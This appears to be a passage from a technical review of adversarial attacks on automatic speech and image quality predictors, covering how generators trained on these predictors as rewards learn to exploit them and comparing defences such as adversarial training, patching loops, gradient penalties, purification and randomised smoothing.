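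Ochiai and colleagues' attack on four predictors, however, hardly changed the score from a fifth, which suggests that shared weaknesses are not widespread. If they were, the attack should have found some that the fifth also had.

UTMOS would have been a limited check on the codec hacks. It did not show the improvement that SSL-MOS showed, but it also did not show that the speech had got worse. A developer would have to treat the lack of improvement in UTMOS as a warning, and would then also reject some real improvements that UTMOS does not detect.

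### Enhancers trained on SSL-MOS

Trained generators give a less reassuring result. The enhancement network that Alavi and Williamson trained on SSL-MOS also gained on NISQA. They repeated the training with two other versions of SSL-MOS as the reward, one retrained three times on its own hacks and one retrained on random changes to codec latents. These are the average changes from the network's state before reinforcement learning:

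| Measure | Original as reward | Retrained on hacks | Retrained on random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | +0.263 | +0.269 | +0.334 |
| NISQA | +0.335 | +0.300 | +0.468 |
| UTMOS | +0.018 | +0.057 | +0.076 |
| DNSMOS | −0.075 | −0.076 | −0.075 |
| PESQ | −0.226 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| ESTOI | −0.057 | −0.038 | −0.043 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | −6.1 | −5.8 | −5.7 |

NISQA rose in all three cases, by more than the reward that training was trying to raise, while ESTOI and SI-SDR fell every time.

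Alavi and Williamson conclude that none of the three other predictors detects the hack. This is plainly right for NISQA. DNSMOS fell while the reward rose, which could have warned a developer, but it fell by the same amount whether or not PESQ got worse, so it could not have shown which reward did the most damage. UTMOS rose by less than a tenth of the reward's gain in the first case, and a developer who expected similar gains from both predictors might have been suspicious.

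The rise in NISQA could come from a transferred exploit or from a real improvement in quality. An enhancer that removes more background noise could make speech sound better, and so raise its NISQA score, while distorting the waveform enough to lower SI-SDR. Without a listening test, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

An exploit that works on one predictor can also fail on a retrained version of it. Before reinforcement learning, the enhancer scored 3.72 on the version of SSL-MOS retrained on hacks. Training the enhancer on the original SSL-MOS raised its score on the original but lowered its score on the retrained version to 2.77. Training it on the retrained version instead raised its score on that version to 3.99, even though its SI-SDR fell almost as far. The retrained version therefore penalized the exploit of the original but still had flaws that an enhancer could exploit.

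Alavi and Williamson note that, without a comparison at matched loudness, they can't tell whether the retrained predictor detected the exploit or just gives lower scores to degraded audio. Either way, the two predictors' scores moved in opposite directions on the same audio, even though the predictors share an architecture, a pretrained network and a set of ratings. Evidently, an exploit may not transfer even between predictors with this much in common.

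### One pattern for many images

Speech research has only these few results. Researchers have tested more predictors of image and video quality, which similarly estimate human ratings from the image or video alone.

Their clearest evidence of transfer between inputs comes from universal perturbations, the fixed patterns that Antsiferova and colleagues added to every image in their comparison of 15 metrics. They made the patterns in three ways for each metric:

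- They computed a one-step gradient attack for each training image and averaged the results.
- They trained the pattern itself to raise the metric's score over batches of images.
- They trained a second network to turn random noise into a pattern that raises the score.

The patterns were built on three image collections and tested on three others, including 24 videos. The figures below show how much the patterns raised a metric's scores, and zero means no change.

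| Metric | Averaged pattern | Trained pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VSFA | 0.014 | 1.151 |
| WSP | 0.012 | 0.784 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.005 | 0.756 |
| LINEARITY | 0.972 | 1.022 |
| PAQ-2-PIQ | 0.873 | 0.943 |
| NIMA | 0.018 | −0.024 |

The averaged pattern barely changed the scores from VSFA, WSP and MDTVSFA, but the trained one raised them substantially. Presumably the changes that suit individual images cancel out in the average, while training optimizes a single pattern across all of them. NIMA barely responded to either pattern. Even the averaged pattern worked on LINEARITY and PAQ-2-PIQ, so these metrics seem to respond to much the same pattern in every image.

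Averaged over the study's nine attacks, the metrics' scores rose by between 0.104 (MANIQA) and 2.591 (FPR) times the full range of each metric's scores before the attack. These gains don't measure transfer between predictors, because Antsiferova and colleagues tested each pattern on the metric they had made it for.

A universal perturbation resembles the exploits a speech generator learns more closely than a PGD attack does. For example, Close and colleagues' enhancers inserted a speech-like sound into many recordings.

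### Most image attacks transfer poorly

An early study, *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), used human viewers to keep the changes invisible. The researchers made several attacked versions of each picture, with different penalties on visible change, and viewers picked out those that looked the same as the original. The process is slow, and the test covered only 12 images. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models* (2025), the attacked images transferred poorly to other predictors. The choice of open predictor also mattered, and in one comparison, swapping it changed the attacked predictor's rank correlation by 0.115.

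The 2025 paper introduced its own attack, FM-GOAT, which needs no viewers. In each round, the attacker computes the predictor's gradient g and the gradient c of a measure of visible difference, such as SSIM, which compares the structure of two images. The attacker then steps in the direction

g − [(g · c) / (c · c)] × c

This removes the part of g that would change the visible-difference measure. For a small enough step, the predicted quality rises and the measure stays about the same. FM-GOAT does this for three such measures at once and concentrates the changes in edges and textures, where people are less likely to see them. In a comparison with four other attacks, more than 350 participants found FM-GOAT's changes the least visible.

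All seven predictors in the study were vulnerable. Even with SSIM held at 0.99 or above (1 means the images are identical), the scores of the two most resistant predictors rose by about 15% of their range. On another set of photographs, at a fixed attack strength, gains ranged from 10% for PaQ-2-PiQ to 74% for TReS.

The researchers then attacked one predictor at a time and scored the results with the others. Transfer was weak, and it was no better between predictors built on the same image-recognition network. They tentatively suggest that the attack mainly aims to distort a predictor's final layers, which differ from model to model even when the earlier layers have the same design. The disturbance also generally grew as it passed through a network, which fits this explanation.

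That result is evidence against the idea that a shared pretrained network explains the transfer from SSL-MOS to UTMOS. It is not decisive, because the image predictors did not all learn from the same ratings, whereas SSL-MOS and UTMOS did for English.

Some attacks transfer well. Antsiferova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, in which small geometric distortions used to attack LPIPS, a learned reference-based metric, also worked on other metrics. Sensitivity to slight warping may be more common across metrics than sensitivity to pixel changes fitted to one network.

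### Attacks designed to transfer

Most attackers in these studies tried to do as well as possible against one predictor. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, set out to fool a predictor whose gradients they couldn't see. They reasoned that predictors trained for the same task should respond similarly to broad changes in an image, and that most of the disagreement between their gradients is noise. Their attack has four steps:

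1. Add faint random noise to the image and compute an open predictor's gradient. Repeat this ten times and average the results.
2. Do the same for two other open predictors and average across all three.
3. Change every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the averaged gradient's sign.
4. Cancel the change wherever the gradient is tiny or the change would be easy to see.

The attack lowers scores above 50 on a 100-point scale and raises the rest. Liu and colleagues tested it on four predictors, attacking each one using the other three. The table gives the average change in the unseen predictor's score on CLIVE, a set of photographs with natural flaws. For the other attacks, the table uses whichever open predictor worked best.

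| Unseen predictor | One gradient step | *Perceptual Attacks* method | Universal pattern | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 8.6 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| DBCNN | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| LinearityIQA | 12.4 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| LIQE | 11.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 15.1 |

The *Perceptual Attacks* method, which takes 200 passes through the network, transferred less well than a single gradient step, although the two changed the images by similar amounts as measured by SSIM. A long search probably fits the attack to quirks of the target predictor that other predictors don't share.

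The universal pattern did surprisingly well against the first three predictors, which are convolutional networks like DNSMOS. It did much worse against LIQE, a transformer, which is a network that relates all parts of its input to one another. Exploits learned by speech generators might transfer better than PGD does if patterns that work on many images also work on many predictors, but the evidence for that link is mixed. On a larger set of photographs, KonIQ-10k, a single gradient step moved three of the four predictors further than the universal pattern did.

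In a separate test against DBCNN, Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time. With one open predictor and no noise averaging, the score moved by 7.0 points. Using three open predictors raised this to 7.8, noise averaging alone raised it to 9.1, and both together raised it to 10.4. Noise averaging, which cleans up the gradient, therefore helped more than adding predictors.

Liu and colleagues also combined the older attacks by averaging their finished perturbations over the three open predictors, which in most cases made transfer worse. This is partly because averaging shrinks the perturbation. If three attacks each change a pixel by e, up or down, and their directions are unrelated, all three agree a quarter of the time and the averaged change is e. Otherwise two of them cancel and the change is e/3, so the average size is e/2. SEGA averages the gradients before taking the sign,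 so the pixels it alters still move by the full amount. This larger change accounts for some of its advantage over the averaged attacks.

Some viewers may well see the changes SEGA makes to an image. On CLIVE, the attacked images had an average SSIM of about 0.86 to 0.88, compared with the limit of 0.99 in one of the FM-GOAT tests, and Liu and colleagues judged visibility from computed measures and example pictures. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Maximization and Targeting* (Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for transferring attacks from image predictors to video predictors.

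### Closed predictors that return scores

An attacker who can submit images and read their scores doesn't need an exploit that transfers from another predictor. In *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked four image predictors this way, with up to 8,000 queries per image. They took fine texture from two high-quality photographs, added it at random strengths to the edges and prominent areas of the target image, and kept each pixel's change below an estimate of what people can see. Whenever the score passed a set boundary, they moved the boundary further away and continued from there.

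They compared this with three attacks made on substitute predictors. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings on CLIVE, so a lower value means a more damaging attack.

| Predictor | Before the attack | Best transferred attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.813 | 0.680 | 0.115 |
| HyperIQA | 0.854 | 0.665 | 0.406 |
| SFA | 0.805 | 0.597 | 0.337 |
| CONTRIQUE | 0.714 | 0.561 | 0.067 |

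By this measure, the query attack did far more damage every time. But SFA's errors were larger after one transferred attack, averaging 22.3 points, compared with 16.5 after the query attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the substitute's similarity to the network inside SFA. That supports the idea that related predictors share weaknesses, although attacks transferred between related predictors had no such advantage in the FM-GOAT tests.

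The query attack's strength depends heavily on how it is run. When Liu and colleagues tried it on DBCNN, the scores before and after the attack still had a rank correlation of 0.84. If a predictor's original scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, that correlation could not then fall below about 0.37, so a result of 0.115 is impossible under the same conditions. A different query attack in the same comparison changed DBCNN's score by 41 points on average, about four times as much as SEGA did, but took about 30 seconds per image, compared with 1.3 seconds for SEGA.

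Attacking a video predictor takes many more queries. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in Video Quality Assessment Models*, divided each frame into square patches, added a random pattern to a few of them, and kept the change if the score moved in the desired direction. With 300 queries per frame, they reduced one predictor's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.788 to −0.031 on one dataset. A ten-second video at 25 frames per second would need 75,000 queries. That would be expensive on a paid service and difficult on one that limits requests, so attackers would have more reason to develop the exploit on another predictor and transfer it.

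A speech quality predictor is much safer from attack if a competition's organisers keep it secret and run it once, after the deadline, than if it returns scores on request, because entrants can't query it or compute its gradients. They can only attack some other predictor and hope the attack transfers.

### How far the image results apply to speech

In the image studies, the same predictors that barely responded to one transferred attack moved by 10 to 18 points on CLIVE when the attacker aimed for transfer, so weak transfer is not a fixed property of quality predictors. Attackers have hardly tried this on speech predictors. PGD and Ochiai and colleagues' method both follow the gradients of the predictors they target, without looking for directions that other predictors share. The fifth predictor's lack of response in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a deliberate transfer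 attack could do.

Image results can't show how large the effect is for speech, because image and speech predictors differ in their inputs, their training ratings and the networks they start from. Liu and colleagues trained all their predictors on the same ratings, and the FM-GOAT study included predictors with the same network design, but neither study isolated the combination that SSL-MOS and UTMOS have.

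The image attacks by Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues also have a different aim. They scramble the ranking by lowering good images' scores and raising bad ones', whereas a speech generator only raises its own score. Shumitskaya and colleagues note that a uniform increase leaves a metric's correlation with human ratings unchanged, so an attack that raises every score could transfer perfectly without affecting the rank correlation. For speech, the average rise in the second predictor's score is therefore a more useful measure than rank correlation.

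The missing experiment is to attack DNSMOS, NISQA, SSL-MOS and UTMOS in turn, on the same recordings, and score every result with all four. This would not be difficult, since Alavi and Williamson have already attacked each predictor with the same codec method and released their models and scripts. Much of the work would be rescoring.

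## Defences that change the predictor

### Retraining DNSMOS on attacked clips

Lin and colleagues attacked DNSMOS in 2022 and also tried to repair it with adversarial training. In this method, a developer attacks a network, labels the attacked inputs with the answers the network should have given, and trains it on them.

It is hard to decide what score an attacked clip should get, because few speech collections include listeners' ratings. Lin and colleagues used the scores that DNSMOS had given the clips before the attack. This makes sense if listeners can't hear the perturbation, since the quality is then unchanged. But the new network also copies the mistakes DNSMOS makes on unattacked clips.

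Write f for the original DNSMOS and g for the new network, which starts with the same weights. For each clip x and its perturbation δ, training minimises

(g(x + δ) − f(x))² + (g(x) − f(x))²

summed over the three scores. The first term teaches g to score the attacked clip as f scored the original. The second, known as a forgetting loss, keeps g's scores for unattacked clips close to the old ones. Without it, g could learn to resist attacks and lose its ability to score ordinary speech.

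The experiment used VCTK-DEMAND, with 11,572 clips for training and 824 for testing, plus an attacked version of each. On the attacked test clips, g's average error was less than half of f's for speech, background and overall quality. Its scores for the unattacked test clips stayed close to f's.

However, Lin and colleagues made all the attacked clips to fool f. They never used the new network's gradients to attack it, so the test measured only whether attacks on f also fool the new network. In the usual form of adversarial training, the developer generates new attacks at every step and then attacks the finished network again. The remaining error could also be large. The attack aimed to move every score by at least two points, so an error slightly under half that size could still be almost a point.

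### The attack-detect-patch loop

Alavi and Williamson let the attacker adapt. Their loop patches SSL-MOS as follows:

1. Train a new EnCodec attacker, like those in the benchmark, against the current predictor.
2. Keep every output that counts as a hack, meaning that its score rose by more than 0.3 while an independent measure got worse.
3. Pair each hack with the codec round trip of the same recording, and label the round trip as the better of the two.
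4. Continue training the predictor on listeners' ratings and on these pairs, including the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Return to step 1 with the patched predictor.

Nobody rates the hacks, so the predictor learns only that a hack should score lower than its round trip. If R is the predictor's score, x̂ the round trip and y the hack, each pair adds the penalty

max(0, 0.5 − (R(x̂) − R(y)))

If the round trip scores 3.0 and the hack 3.4, the penalty is 0.9. The penalty is zero when the hack scores at least half a point below the round trip. MetricGAN also alternates between training a generator and correcting the predictor that scores its output, but it can calculate the true PESQ of each new output, whereas here the size of the correction is a guess.

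The loop trains the predictor to lower its score by at least half a point for each hack, and this guess may be too large. Hacks on the original SSL-MOS lowered ESTOI by only 0.023 on average and SI-SDR by about 1 dB, and they barely changed the scores from UTMOS and DNSMOS. Listeners might not notice such changes at all.

Using the round trip as the better recording prevents the predictor from avoiding the penalty by marking down everything that has passed through the codec, which it could do if the raw recording were used instead. In a comparison with one run of each version, attackers succeeded on 1% of recordings by the third round with the round trip, and on 17% with the raw recording.

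The loop adapts a method for language models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training attackers to write text that a reward model overrates, then adding that text to the reward model's training data. These attackers succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 1% to 8% for text from ordinary over-optimisation. A developer who relied on ordinary over-optimisation would therefore collect far fewer examples.

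### Success rates before and after patching

Alavi and Williamson patched three copies of SSL-MOS and trained a new attacker against each. They also tested two kinds of attack the loop had not used, one through a different codec (DAC) and one with PGD on the waveform. A "multi-space" version of the loop used hacks from all three kinds of attack.

For comparison, they trained other copies for the same number of steps on pairs made without a trained attacker or a hack detector. The worse recording in each pair contained Gaussian noise, a PGD perturbation, or a random shift of the EnCodec latents. The last column below shows the rank correlation with listeners' ratings of whole systems, averaged over 12 test sets from outside the main training data.

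| Version of SSL-MOS | EnCodec attack | DAC attack | PGD | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.999 | 0.731 |
| One round of patching | 0.050 | 0.161 | 1.000 | 0.690 |
| Two rounds | 0.017 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.682 |
| Three rounds | 0.137 | 0.127 | 1.000 | 0.637 |
| Three rounds, multi-space | 0.082 | 0.016 | 0.841 | 0.552 |
| Gaussian noise pairs | 0.270 | 0.230 | 1.000 | 0.722 |
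| PGD pairs | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.969 | 0.635 |
| Random latent pairs | 0.019 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.696 |

Two rounds of patching worked well against the EnCodec attack, but the third undid much of the improvement. Alavi and Williamson had preregistered three rounds, so they couldn't present the second round as their result. Between the original and the third round, the attack's success rate fell by 38 percentage points for one copy and rose by 7 and 4 points for the other two. Their first preregistered hypothesis, that the loop would harden the predictor against this attack, therefore failed. It would have passed if they had measured each gain from the raw recording instead of the codec round trip.

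The attacker from the first round never succeeded against the patched predictors, but a new attacker succeeded on up to 38% of recordings after three rounds. A test that used only old attacks, like the one on DNSMOS, would have found no successful attacks.

Some attacks on the third-round predictor produced large gains, raising its score by more than one point on 4.5% of recordings. The gain at the 90th percentile was 0.65 points, compared with 0.36 for the original predictor.

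Training on random shifts of the latents matched the loop's best result, an attack success rate of 1.9%, and kept slightly more agreement with listeners. This baseline had the advantage of more training data, with 19,900 pairs compared with the loop's 5,800 to 8,900. Still, random pairs take almost no effort to make, so they are worth trying before training any attackers. They probably work because random shifts cover many directions, including some that an attacker would find.

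Neither method protected against other kinds of attack, and PGD still succeeded on essentially every recording. Only the PGD pairs and the multi-space loop reduced its success rate, to 97% and 84%. Both defences trained the predictor on weaker versions of PGD, with 5 and 10 steps, whereas the test used 50.

The DAC results suggest that patching may have made the predictor easier to attack, but three attackers per version are too few to be sure. DAC attackers had some success against every copy patched on EnCodec hacks. The original's low average success rate comes from three copies, with a standard deviation of 0.113. Since a success rate can't be negative, these figures are possible only if attackers hacked about 20% of recordings on one copy and almost none on the other two.

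### Lower agreement with listeners

On BVCC, the data it was trained on, the patched predictor ranked systems almost as well as before. Its correlation with listeners was 0.920 after three rounds, compared with 0.922 for the original, and the drop was within the preregistered margin of 0.02. The typical error of individual scores rose slightly, from about 0.48 to 0.52 points.

On unfamiliar speech, the correlation fell from 0.731 to 0.637, and to 0.552 for the multi-space version. A developer who validated the patch only on BVCC would have missed these drops, which matter more than the BVCC result to anyone scoring recordings from a new system or language.

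The damage was worst on noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a predictor that has learned to mark down perturbed audio also marks down noisy audio too heavily. But the copy trained on pairs with Gaussian noise lost only 0.009 in correlation, which doesn't fit this explanation well. One difference is that audible noise makes speech worse, so what a predictor learns from those pairs is mostly true. Learning to take off half a point for barely audible changes is more likely to distort its other scores.

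The multi-space version's scores rise by 0.95 points after a round trip through EnCodec. The ranking penalty may be responsible, because it depends only on the gap between the round trip's score and the hack's. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by raising the first score as well as by lowering the second. The penalty doesn't always have this effect, since the round trip's score fell by 0.27 in the loop that used only EnCodec attacks.

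### Enhancers trained on patched predictors

A patched predictor could still be a better reward, even if a determined attacker can beat it. Alavi and Williamson trained enhancers with three versions of SSL-MOS as the reward, which tests this. PESQ fell by 0.226 with the original version and by only 0.034 with the version patched over three rounds. It rose by 0.019 with the version trained on random latent pairs.

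Alavi and Williamson conclude that enhancers hack patched predictors far less. The PESQ results support this, since most of the drop disappeared even though the patched reward rose as much as the original. A single run with the second-round predictor gave the same PESQ change of −0.034. But the difference in PESQ could be due to chance, because the three runs for each reward varied so much (standard deviations of 0.170 for the original and 0.126 for the third-round predictor). A simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.2.

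Patching the reward helped the other measures less. ESTOI still fell by about two thirds as much as with the original reward, and SI-SDR fell by about 6 dB with every reward. Another preregistered hypothesis, that patching would reduce the number of measures that got worse, also failed, because an average of 2.33 measures worsened with either reward.

SI-SDR may understate how much patching helped. The enhancer adjusts the loudness of 32 frequency bands over time, and some adjustments can lower SI-SDR without sounding bad. If patching had removed only the audible part of the damage, PESQ would recover and SI-SDR would stay low. A listening test could check this, but nobody has run one on these enhancers. For now, the patched predictors are safer by PESQ, but the much simpler random baseline is just as safe.

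### Hardening a reward for emotional speech

*RRPO* is the only one of these speech defences with a listening test of the resulting generator, although its reward model recognises emotion rather than predicting quality. The researchers, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, started with the text-to-speech system CosyVoice2. When trained with DiffRO, an earlier method that passes the reward model's gradient back into the generator, the system learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants that the reward model misclassified as emotion.

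To prevent this, the researchers continued training the reward model on 10,000 Mandarin recordings from one speaker, each labelled with one of five emotions. They changed the training in three ways:

- Label smoothing makes the model less certain. The target for an angry recording becomes 0.92 for anger and 0.02 for each other emotion, where before it was 1 and 0.
- Energy-adaptive mixup overlays part of one recording on another and blends their labels according to the length and loudness of the added part. The model's answer then has to change gradually between examples.
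- Adversarial training perturbs the model's internal features in the direction that increases its error most, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native speakers of Mandarin rated the results on 50 sentences:

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
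| With DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| With RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

RRPO had the best average on both scales. The DiffRO system beat ordinary fine-tuning on emotion but scored lower on naturalness, which is the sign of reward hacking. However, its naturalness score was only 0.04 below CosyVoice2's, well within the margin of error. The test is better evidence that the hardened reward helped than that the original reward did serious harm.

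It is also unclear which of the three changes helped. The researchers compared them only by how accurately the reward model recognised emotions in other datasets. Mixup gave the largest gain on most of these datasets, while adversarial training improved accuracy on one and slightly lowered it on two. Part of the benefit may come from training the reward model on more human labels.

The researchers suggest using the same approach for audio quality, but they did not try it. Mixup would need rethinking, because overlaying a happy voice on a sad one plausibly mixes the two emotions, but overlaying two clean recordings that each deserve a quality score of 5 doesn't produce a recording that deserves a 5.

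### Lowering the label for visible damage

Research on image quality offers a less arbitrary way to label attacked examples. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) lowers the human rating according to how much the attack changed the picture. With SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, the new label is

new rating = SSIM × original rating

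A picture rated 4 whose attacked version has an SSIM of 0.95 gets a label of 3.8. This drop of 0.2 falls between those of the two speech methods, one of which leaves the score unchanged while the other requires a drop of at least half a point.

Agreement with viewers fell only slightly, with rank correlation dropping by no more than 1.8% for the four reference-free predictors in the study. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images also mattered. One predictor's correlation fell from 0.931 to 0.837 when it trained only on attacked images, without a normal training phase first.

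The protection was also broader than in the speech loop. Training against a simple one-step attack made one predictor more resistant to almost all of 16 other attacks. The exception was an attack that changes colours without adding a noise-like pattern. Similarly, patching SSL-MOS against codec attacks did not protect it against PGD. A speech version could use PESQ or a measure of audible difference to decide how much to lower ratings, but it would inherit that measure's mistakes.

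### Penalising steep gradients

Adversarial training needs examples of attacks. Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, instead reduce the quantity that makes small attacks work. In the first-order formula, that is the sum of the absolute gradients, so training adds a penalty on it:

prediction error + λ × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)²

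Minimising the penalty exactly would mean differentiating the network twice, which is slow for large networks. Liu and colleagues estimate the sum by taking a small step and measuring how much the score changes:

|f(x + h × sign(gradient)) − f(x)| / h

The method was tested on four predictors. Changes in score are on a 100-point scale, and each entry shows the value without the penalty, then with it.

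| Predictor | Rank correlation with viewers, no attack | Typical change, one-step attack | Typical change, *Perceptual Attacks* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 0.1 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | 32.8 → 19.1 | 64.0 → 14.5 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 → 0.820 | 48.1 → 37.0 | 115.7 → 80.9 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.08 → 0.19 |

The attacker had the gradients of the retrained predictors, so this is a fairer test than the one on DNSMOS. Most attacks became weaker, but LinearityIQA remained easy to exploit, with score changes of 37 and 81 points. The method helped less against perturbations made on other networks, which had done less damage before retraining. A larger λ increased protection but reduced agreement with viewers. In a separate comparison, *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training*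 found its own method more resistant than the gradient penalty.

Nobody appears to have tried this penalty on a modern speech quality predictor. The closest case is Quality-Net, whose smoothness constraint did not stop an enhancement network from exploiting the predictor.

The penalty could also make a predictor less sensitive to real damage, which would help score-preserving attacks. Tests of the method on speech should include these attacks as well as attacks that raise the score.

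### Cleaning the recording before scoring it

Purification tries to remove any perturbation from each input before the predictor scores it, without changing the predictor's weights. It comes with no guarantee. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 17 purifiers on seven image quality predictors, comparing attackers who didn't know about the purifier with attackers who could use its gradients. Errors are differences from the original image's score, as a percentage of the predictor's range.

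| Purifier | Rank correlation with viewers, no attack | Error, unaware attacker | Error, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.3 | – |
| Mirroring the image | 0.768 | 9.8 | 88.3 |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 14.1 | 81.1 |
| DISCO (a trained network) | 0.688 | 8.6 | 55.3 |
| Differentiable JPEG compression | 0.729 | 11.9 | 32.4 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.5 | 27.6 |
| Random rotation | 0.667 | 10.7 | 19.2 |

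Mirroring an image doesn't change its quality, but it moves a carefully fitted perturbation to the wrong place. An attacker who knows about the defence can mirror the perturbation too. The results varied widely between predictors and attacks, so the 88.3 figure doesn't prove that mirroring is worse than no defence. Random purifiers held up better because the attacker can't predict exactly what they will do.

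The speech equivalent of mirroring an image is to multiply every sample by −1, which is inaudible and takes little computation. This might disrupt waveform attacks on SSL-MOS and UTMOS, which take the raw waveform as input, but it would not protect DNSMOS or NISQA, because it leaves their spectrograms unchanged. An attacker who knew about this defence could easily get round it.

DiffPure adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. It was among the more resistant purifiers, but on unattacked images it lowered the predictor's agreement with viewers from 0.748 to 0.566, probably because the diffusion model also changes the defects that the predictor should detect.

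The audio version, AudioPure, has helped to protect systems that recognise emotions or speakers. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* that most of its protection for speaker verification came from adding the noise. Skipping the slow stage that removes the noise made little difference to the error rate. They then trained a network to choose noise that disrupts attacks while keeping the speaker recognisable.

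This approach doesn't carry over easily to speech quality. Adding noise to a recording doesn't change who is speaking, but noise is one of the things a quality predictor measures. Removing the noise afterwards helps only in part. When Bai and colleagues added a diffusion denoiser to their method, the cleaned recordings reached a PESQ of 3.59, well short of the maximum of about 4.5. The denoiser could also remove the hiss from a hissy phone call and cause the predictor to give the call a high score.

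A neural codec might be a gentler purifier, since a round trip through EnCodec changes the four predictors' scores by no more than 0.14 on average. Researchers have used codecs to protect speaker verification, and a codec could remove much of a PGD perturbation, although nobody seems to have published a test on speech quality predictors. EnCodec would be less useful against an attack made in its own latents, because it can reproduce that kind of change. If developers trained a generator on the purified score, the generator could also learn which changes survive the purifier.

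### Smoothing the score

Randomised smoothing is the only defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It scores many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. For quality predictors, the usual version takes the median:

smoothed score = median of f(x + random noise)

Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, apply this to image quality. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and measure an attack by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the length is at most ε, the smoothed score after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the noisy scores before it:

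Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 16% of an image's noisy copies score below 3.1 and 84% score below 3.4, no attack of length ε can move the smoothed score outside the range from 3.1 to 3.4. The developer estimates the percentiles from a sample, typically 2,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability. It limits only how far an attack can move the score, which may already be inaccurate.

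For speech waveforms, the required noise would be much louder than the speech. PGD moves each of the 48,000 samples in a three-second clip by up to 0.002, so the perturbation's Euclidean length can reach 0.002 × √48,000, or about 0.44. If speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 would be about 19 dB louder. Halving the noise would widen the guaranteed score range to the 2nd and 98th percentiles and still leave the speech inaudible. Smoothing could therefore guarantee stable scores only against attacks much smaller than the one that defeats SSL-MOS.

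Even on images, noise quickly makes the scores useless. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, averaged the results for three reference-free predictors:

| Method | Rank correlation, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| With a denoiser before scoring | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| With the *Stochastic BIQA* denoiser | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
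| Noise added to internal features | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The denoiser from *Stochastic BIQA* learns to restore images and to keep them in the order that viewers ranked them. The last row shows the method from *FS-IQA*, which passes the clean image through most of the network once, adds noise to the 512 numbers it outputs, and scores the noisy versions with a small final network.

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because noise of 0.5 in the features protects against different attacks than noise of 0.5 in the pixels. Shumitskaya and colleagues convert feature noise to pixel noise by dividing it by the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change to the image. That factor comes from a linear approximation, so the resulting limit on image changes is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee. The method also gives no limit for about 1.5% of images.

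Adding noise to the features would not protect SSL-MOS in its present form. The predictor averages its features and passes them through a single linear layer, so random noise raises the score as often as it lowers it and leaves the median unchanged. A developer would first have to replace that layer with a more complex network, as *FS-IQA* does.

Nobody appears to have applied smoothing to a speech quality predictor. Using a smoothed predictor as a training reward would take a lot of computation if each score required 2,000 passes through the whole network. The DNSMOS-only run in *FlowSE-GRPO* scored about 270,000 candidates, which would have required about 540 million passes. Adding noise to the features avoids most of this computation and takes 33 milliseconds per image when the user doesn't need the limits. But the guarantee covers only small changes to one recording, and a generator in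 training can change its output by any amount.
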